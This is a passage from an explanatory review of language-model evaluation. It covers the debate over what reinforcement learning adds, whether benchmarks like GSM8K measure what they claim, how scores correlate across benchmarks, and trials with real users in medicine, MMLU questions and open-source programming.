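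With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. Lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved each problem at least once. Short training mostly taught it the expected format, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment in which researchers taught models to solve artificial problems by working forwards, backwards or both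 ways. Reinforcement learning helped models that had learned both strategies choose the better one for each problem. Models that had learned only one improved on longer problems for a while, then levelled off without discovering the other.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the use of pass@256 as evidence. It points out that a typical training run makes eight attempts at each problem, and that if one in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise it, but can make the model abandon unusual approaches that it needs for other problems. A falling average pass@256 could therefore hide real gains.

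Chen and colleagues followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their full method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, which is only three more problems out of 30. Some apparent new abilities may also be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analyze this noise separately.

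When a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to strengthen. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models past such problems. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a training programme can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. But the new approaches came from a teacher, as in distillation, so the result only partly answers Yue and colleagues.

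Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new complex abilities by improving the simpler steps that make them up. If a solution takes 20 steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 70% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole problem from about one in 1,250 to more than one in three. The model now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before, even though training only made existing steps more reliable.

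Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability also requires reliable success. By their standard, a model cannot do a kind of problem if no prompt gets it above 2% on that kind, even if its pass@256 is over 99%. Pass@k is useful for finding out what training could build on, but it is a much weaker guide to what someone will get from one attempt, particularly if they cannot tell which of 256 answers is right.

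Greater reliability seems to explain most, but not all, of the gain for the small models in these experiments. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary reinforcement learning, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but could solve 5.4% that the base model had not solved. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how close a task is to the edge of the model's competence. None of these experiments shows what the much larger training runs at leading companies add.

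The dispute also affects how to read Wang and Heckel's result, because the practice they gave the models was itself reinforcement learning. It may have given the base model some of the same gains in reliability that its descendants already had. If so, the descendants' lead was real, but a little training was enough to reproduce it. The experiment can't distinguish this from the base model merely becoming familiar with the task, because the same training may both reveal an ability and improve it, as with other kinds of fine-tuning.

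### Who needs a practised score

Zhang and colleagues accept that most people use a model without further training, and say that equal practice measures a model's potential, while ordinary testing measures whether it is ready to use. A company choosing a model to fine-tune on its own insurance claims should care about potential. Qwen1.5-14B's potential doesn't help someone using a chatbot if the model answers badly today. But an ordinary benchmark score may not help that person much either, if it reflects the model's practice with lettered options and the person's questions don't include them.

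Giving every model the same practice also takes a lot of computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. With a very small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel's procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning on worked solutions took 32 times as long.

The evidence comes from fairly small open models. The largest had 70 billion weights in the 2024 study, 14 billion in the study of rankings and 8 billion in the clinical test. Many companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their best models, and Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this, not the method. The newer models in the 2024 study gained little from extra practice, so today's leading models, which have presumably had even more practice, might gain little on familiar kinds of exam. They could still gain on an unusual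 exam, as the Qwen3 models did with the patient cases.

Wang and Heckel's shortcut doesn't extend easily to the software tasks in many current benchmarks. Two correct programs can look completely different, so picking the most common output is a poor way to find a program that works.

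## Reviews of whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Giving every model the same practice makes a comparison fairer, but the questions may still measure the wrong ability. A test of "reasoning" could mostly measure careful reading or quick arithmetic. Researchers can look for this problem by studying the benchmarks, starting with the ability each one is supposed to measure and how its creators chose the questions.

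### One benchmark in detail

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a good example of construct validity in practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into an ability, a task and a scoring rule. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and the scoring rule gives the model a mark if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

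To solve a GSM8K word problem, a model has to understand the story, choose the right steps and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part went wrong. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors, but other testers may not do the same. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 3 × (12 − 4), and having the scoring program calculate the result, so that a model that reasons correctly doesn't lose the mark for bad multiplication.

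Benchmark scores can also overstate what a model can do. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes another check, GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in a standard set of problems. These changes lowered scores by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered them by up to 65 points, and by 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Ordinary school problems rarely contain irrelevant details, so the original score was weak evidence of whether a model could ignore them.

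Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning.

### Early calls for realistic tasks

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) considered programs that people operate in ordinary language, such as voice assistants. They proposed starting with a group of people who need help with some task, and recording them as they give instructions to a human operator playing the machine. Researchers would then train a model on these records and ask the same kind of people how well it served them.

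Most benchmarks departed from this in at least one of five ways. Some used computer-generated language or invented games. Others took their questions from people who would never use the system, gave those people scripts to follow, or allowed only one question per conversation.

A benchmark's questions can differ from those people would ask in practice. VQA is a set of more than 750,000 questions about photographs. Its creators mentioned helping visually impaired people as a use, but they collected the questions from sighted workers, whom they told to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. These questions were often conversational or incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Models of the time performed poorly on them.

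Natural Questions, on which GPT-3 did badly, is one of the better benchmarks by this standard, because its questions are ones people typed into a search engine. But it treats each question separately. In a small study that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36% of the questions people asked a database depended on the earlier conversation. Since realistic data is expensive, de Vries and colleagues advised researchers to start with small realistic test sets and keep training on artificial data if necessary.

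Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticized benchmarks presented as measuring something as broad as language understanding. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, sorted into arbitrary rooms such as "The Carrot Room". They saw the same arbitrariness in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Its creators gathered 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. Doing well on the remaining tasks shows only that a model can do those tasks, not that it understands English.

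A test can be informative without including everything, as a poll can without reaching every voter. But pollsters know which population their sample should represent, and GLUE's creators had no comparable list of language tasks to draw from. Brunswik made the same complaint about psychology experiments. Raji and colleagues didn't think adding more tasks would solve the problem. They wanted benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as close analysis of errors, for broader questions.

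Such criticism is older than large language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 and identified 22 recurring concerns about how researchers evaluate language technology, including construct validity.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common these weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that clearly didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

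The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on each paper, covering the ability it set out to test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. These are some of the results:

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses tasks constructed for the test, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Reuses data from other benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
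| Picks some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence that it measures the intended ability | 53.4% |

Defining what a benchmark tests may not resolve disagreement about it, since about half of the benchmarks tested something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Choosing questions for convenience can cause less obvious problems. For example, an exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that takes its problems from that exam won't show how a model handles awkward numbers.

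Most of these papers did not report uncertainty, so readers could not judge whether a two-point lead was more than chance. Few-shot prompting was less common than its role in the GPT-3 paper might suggest. Of the 293 entries for which the reviewers recorded an answer, 79 used it or a similar technique.

The paper reports that 31.2% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting. In its appendix, however, the detailed counts show that the reviewers marked the benchmark as realistic in itself in 119 entries. Only 23 entries, about 5%, compared the benchmark's results with those from a more realistic setting, such as comparing a model's marks on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors.

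The reviewers found the claims in 435 entries consistent with the paper's own definition and objected in 18. Exaggeration may therefore come more often from loose definitions, or from people who cite the scores later. Raji and colleagues give an example from 2021, when Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE an important milestone toward general AI.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. Benchmark creators should:

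1. Define the ability and say what the test leaves out.
2. Keep other skills from affecting the score, for instance by testing separately whether a model can produce the required format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any data they reuse.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty.
7. Study the errors models make, to see whether they come from lacking the ability or from something else.
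8. Explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and it ends in 2024, before the recent shift towards long agent tasks. Usually one person judged each paper. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

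Even a perfect review of this kind would show only how people build benchmarks, not how wrong a particular score is. A benchmark without error bars may still rank models correctly, and one that defines its subject well may have mistakes in its answer key. GSM8K had no error analysis and no private questions, yet the reviewers judged it a reasonable test of school mathematics. Estimating the error in a score requires comparing it with a better measure of the same ability, which hardly any of the papers did.

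### What people choosing a model need

People who use benchmarks to make decisions have similar doubts. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks when adopting or developing models. Fodor reports that most found it hard to connect the questions with real tasks or with what their customers wanted. One said that anybody who read through the questions in MMLU would realize they were "awful". The paper concludes that scores can show relative progress but are of limited help in deciding whether to deploy a model. It recommends involving specialists in designing benchmarks, and says that even an ideal benchmark would probably not remove the need for human evaluation.

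Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, tried involving specialists in this way. They brought 23 people who work in or around journalism, including reporters, editors, engineers and academics, to a one-day workshop. Small groups discussed six uses of AI, such as fact-checking, summarizing and extracting information from documents. Other sessions covered six values, including accuracy, transparency and timeliness. For each value, participants considered how an AI system might violate it and how to set up a test case for the violation.

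They had trouble turning a specific newsroom task into something measurable and choosing a score that reflected their values. Suppose a reporter uses a model to find every official named in 500 pages of council minutes. The reporter may lose a lead if the model misses a name, and the newspaper may accuse an innocent person if the model invents one. An ordinary accuracy score could count these as equal errors, so a useful test would have to report them separately. The people running a newsroom also wanted different things from an evaluation.

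Li and colleagues responded with a prototype "cookbook" for extracting information, meant to help journalists build evaluations for their own work. Newsrooms with different documents could get different results, so this approach gives up the single ranking that makes a public benchmark convenient. The workshop participants all had some experience with AI tools for news, and newcomers might have had other priorities. A workshop is a good way to learn which tasks and errors matter to a profession, but it doesn't show whether scores on the resulting test predict performance in a newsroom.

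### The case against reading scores as ability

Fodor draws the strongest conclusion from these problems, arguing that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate a model's general cognitive ability. Developers aim for high scores, so they fit their models to the tests. Similarly, coaching people for IQ tests raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 got 65% of the fixed, public physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones.

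Fodor also argues that a task which requires intelligence in a person may not require it in a machine, as chess programs showed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts scored four times as high as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as high on the easier ones. Models did about equally well on the harder and easier questions. Fodor takes this as a sign that models answer the questions in a different way than people do, possibly by relying on superficial patterns.

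However, much of this evidence against test scores comes from other tests. If a model's poor results on reworded or newly generated problems show that it reasons badly, then a well-designed test can reveal something about ability. The argument is therefore stronger against particular benchmarks than against benchmarks in general.

Newer results also weaken the claim about the models themselves. In February 2025, Fodor doubted that reasoning models had stopped relying on superficial patterns as their predecessors did. But fragile shortcuts alone can hardly explain GPT-5's very long additions or the best models' consistency on Humanity's First Exam. The criticism that few benchmark creators check their scores against real work still holds, and the counts in the 2025 review support it.

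### Why different benchmarks agree

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that models which do well on one tend to do well on others. This would be surprising if each test measured only its own peculiarities. The research group Epoch AI measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Like Kendall's τ, the coefficient is 1 for identical rankings. Its median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

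Psychologists expect a test's scores to correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). These benchmarks have good convergent validity but weaker discriminant validity. If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate with coding scores almost as closely as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, they are weak evidence about mathematical ability in particular.

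The agreement can also come largely from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose there are three generations of three models each, and every newer model beats every older one on both benchmarks, but the two benchmarks rank the models within each generation in opposite orders. The correlation over all nine models is still 0.8. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, some of which rest on as few as five shared models.

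Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities that could explain all the correlations at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since it suggests that many of them measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations among 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, a period long enough for differences between generations to matter a great deal.

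Model size explains part of the common factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The average correlation between scores on them was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Among models of similar size, those that do better on one kind of problem therefore still tend to do better on others.

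The number of factors depends on the statistical method too. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When he rescaled the scores to allow for their flattening near the top and bottom, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The same scores can therefore seem to show one general ability or two large ones.

The most thorough recent analysis is by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They used the results of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's public ranking. After comparing six possible structures, they chose one in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a general ability, an ability specific to that benchmark, and the question's difficulty:

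P(correct) = σ(a × general + b × specific − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, while a and b show how much the question depends on each ability. General ability rose reliably with model size. Apart from this general effect, size clearly helped only on MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge. Models that used a chat template, a sign of instruction training, tended to have a higher specific score for following instructions and a lower one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging all six benchmarks would hide this trade-off.

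Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random, and some of their more flexible statistical models still fitted well. A benchmark's name is therefore an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common. When they ranked the language models by general ability alone, allowing for differences in training and in who had submitted the model, about 90% of the top tenth of the public ranking stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The public ranking was therefore good at identifying roughly strong models but very poor at identifying the best one. Many of these models are altered copies of the same few base models, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

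The general factor might reflect one underlying ability or companies that work on everything at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations and notes that they predict nearly the same scores. One dimension captured about half of the variation in its data. Models that scored high on a second, much weaker dimension were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, this is slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

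The difference matters to anyone with an unusual task, because a model with high scores will probably do well on it if the deep explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, the scores are little help in predicting performance on work that no developer has trained for. Correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because every number in the calculation comes from a benchmark. Epoch AI suggests testing the models on tasks unlike any in their training, but outsiders don't know what that training contained.

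## Trials in which people use the model

Only about 5% of the entries in the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks compared scores with results from a more realistic setting. One way to make that comparison is to give people a model and a task and measure how well they do. Another is to show the model's work to the experts who would decide whether to accept it.

### A chatbot as medical adviser

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five responses, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might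 have.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose how to respond to each scenario and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

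Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these people did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between 33% and 46%.

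On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming medical conditions, but it found no significant difference between the groups in deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient.

### Where the exchange broke down

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time, so they had the necessary medical knowledge. The researchers searched the participants' conversations and found at least one relevant condition in 66% of those with GPT-4o, 67% with Llama 3 and 73% with Command R+. Even when a relevant condition came up, at most about half of the participants included one in their final answer.

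Participants often gave the models too little information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out something important. The person supplied more information later in only seven of those. One participant with symptoms of gallstones never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the signs of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, but Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model.

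Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models usually skip this questioning because they start with a case someone has already described. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of them from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

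So the low scores may show that the models were weak at interviewing patients, but they don't show that the models lacked medical knowledge. Instructing the same models to ask about missing symptoms might have helped, but the trial didn't test this. Google has since tried using a chatbot to interview patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors monitored all the conversations. They stepped in to correct or add something in up to six, but no conversation met the safety criteria for ending it early. The study involved only one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

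### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition from the study's scenarios. With five solved examples in the prompt, the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while people using that model were less than 20% accurate on the matching scenario.

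The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results across the scenarios. Some of this is probably noise, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. The size of the gap between the exam scores and people's results is stronger evidence than the lack of correlation.

The researchers then replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o told to act as patients with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right response 57% of the time. They were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants. One model following one set of instructions is unlikely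 to reproduce the many ways people leave out information.

Another cheap method uses questions in patients' own words but leaves out the conversation. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 888 answers by four chatbots to 222 questions that patients had asked. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, and the rates for the other two chatbots fell in between. This method tests whether a reply is sound, but not whether a patient would understand or follow it.

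More natural wording doesn't always make models less cautious. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) reports tests in which six newer models judged how urgently a patient needed care. When the description included objective findings, 76 of the 110 errors overstated the urgency. When the description contained only symptoms, slightly more than half of the errors understated the urgency.

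### Turning an exam into a conversation

In the medical trial, people did worse than the models' scores alone would suggest. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found cases where people did better than those scores would suggest, as well as cases where they did worse. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and recruited 650 people online for the main study. Each person answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

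The researchers also tested the models alone, in more than one way. In the few-shot test, the prompt contained five solved examples and the model could reply only with a letter. In the free-text test, it saw the question and options and could answer however it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted its choice. These are the percentages of right answers for GPT-4o:

| Subject | Model alone, few-shot | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
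|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 74 | 99 | 78 | 90–92 |
| High-school mathematics | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70–73 |
| College mathematics | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 78–79 |

The last column has ranges because some participants tried each question themselves before consulting the model, while others went straight to it.

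GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school mathematics in a few-shot test, while people using it scored 70% to 73%, around 30 points more than people working alone. The few-shot test understated how useful the model was, probably because it had to reply with one letter and couldn't work through the problem first. When it could write out its work, GPT-4o scored 85%, which is higher than people scored with its help. Whether people using a model score above or below its benchmark result therefore depends partly on how the tester ran the benchmark.

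People using Llama-3.1-8b sometimes did better than the model did alone under either test. On conceptual physics, they scored 67% to 73%, compared with 62% for the model answering freely and 46% for people alone. Their lead over the model there could be due to chance, but on moral scenarios they beat it by more than 20 points. The model contributed little to that result, since people working alone did at least as well. People using the model could evidently recognize some of its mistakes.

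GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank, from 25 points when each model answered freely alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. Someone choosing between the models by their solo scores would have expected a much larger advantage from GPT-4o than these users got.

Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people using GPT-4o gave wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the conversations did not begin with a close rewording of the question, and people often left out information needed to solve it, as the participants in the medical trial did.

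The set-up encouraged this because Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on a screen. A student who can paste in a homework problem would probably get results closer to the free-text score. MMLU questions also have one right answer among four options, so the study can't show how people fare with open-ended requests.

Chang and colleagues had more success with simulated users than Bean and colleagues did. They fine-tuned a simulator on the real conversations and tested it on questions it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, the simulated users made too few mistakes. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. For Llama, however, the free-text score had a correlation of 0.61 with people's accuracy,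 so the fine-tuned simulator was only slightly better than a much simpler test.

### Programmers on their own projects

The evaluation group METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in programming, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

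The trial estimated the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they took by 24%. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. In the trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they could not, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

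The developers' forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the jobs took, so they could tell long jobs from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of the tools. They could leave AI switched off even when they were allowed to use it, so a developer who always knew when it would help would have lost no time. The slowdown therefore reflects the developers' decisions about when to use the tools as well as what the tools could do.

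Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI. They already knew their projects very well, which left less for a model to contribute. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions that the models didn't pick up. The models were also unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up the models' output. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others. With so few people, these comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

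Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. They also thought better prompting or fine-tuning on each project could produce a speed-up with the same models.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues call the data an unreliable signal of AI's true effect.

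The main problem was that a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

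An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has eight small jobs that each take two hours by hand and 5% less with AI, and two big jobs that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten jobs would take 56 hours without AI and 19.2 with it, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the small jobs, the measured saving will be 5%. The 66% figure may overstate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have attempted the big jobs.

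One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while several AI agents ran in the background, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR concluded that the raw results probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 20% speed-up after allowing for the missing tasks and developers, compared with 6% in the data as collected, but its assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect.

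Some of this selection had already occurred in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he kept tasks out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, or if they were large, open-ended and hard to define in advance.

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026), reporting on one such survey, calls the method a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

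### Would the project accept the code?

While the developers in METR's first trial were losing time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 500 real bug fixes from 12 popular Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and its fix counts if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and may ask for changes or reject it.

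METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a repair. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted in the past, and this time approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency:

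adjusted acceptance = share of the model's repairs accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted acceptance is 50%. On average, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

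Some repairs were rejected for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke something else or didn't fix the original fault. The repairs that didn't fix the fault had still passed the tests meant to check that they did.

Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, a project's tests often check for one particular change. METR assumed that the maintainers would turn down every repair that failed the tests. When it checked this assumption on 27 faults, it found only one for which the tests had rejected a good repair. This suggests that such errors were uncommon in these three projects, though the sample is small. Epoch AI now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

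METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) similarly regard such audits as a partial correction to benchmark scores, since the audits don't show the most an agent could achieve.

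The audit was not fully realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and might have recognized some of the human repairs. The repairs were also small; the human ones changed about 17 lines on average. METR found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

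### How quickly the results age

A trial with users measures how a person and a model perform together through a particular interface, and all three can change within months. By the time the medical trial appeared in a journal, its conversations were more than a year old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will benefit. A new interface that prompts users for missing symptoms could change the result even if the model's weights stayed the same.

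METR's first trial used tools from February to June 2025. The participant who described holding back tasks thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though its second trial provided only very weak evidence of how much.

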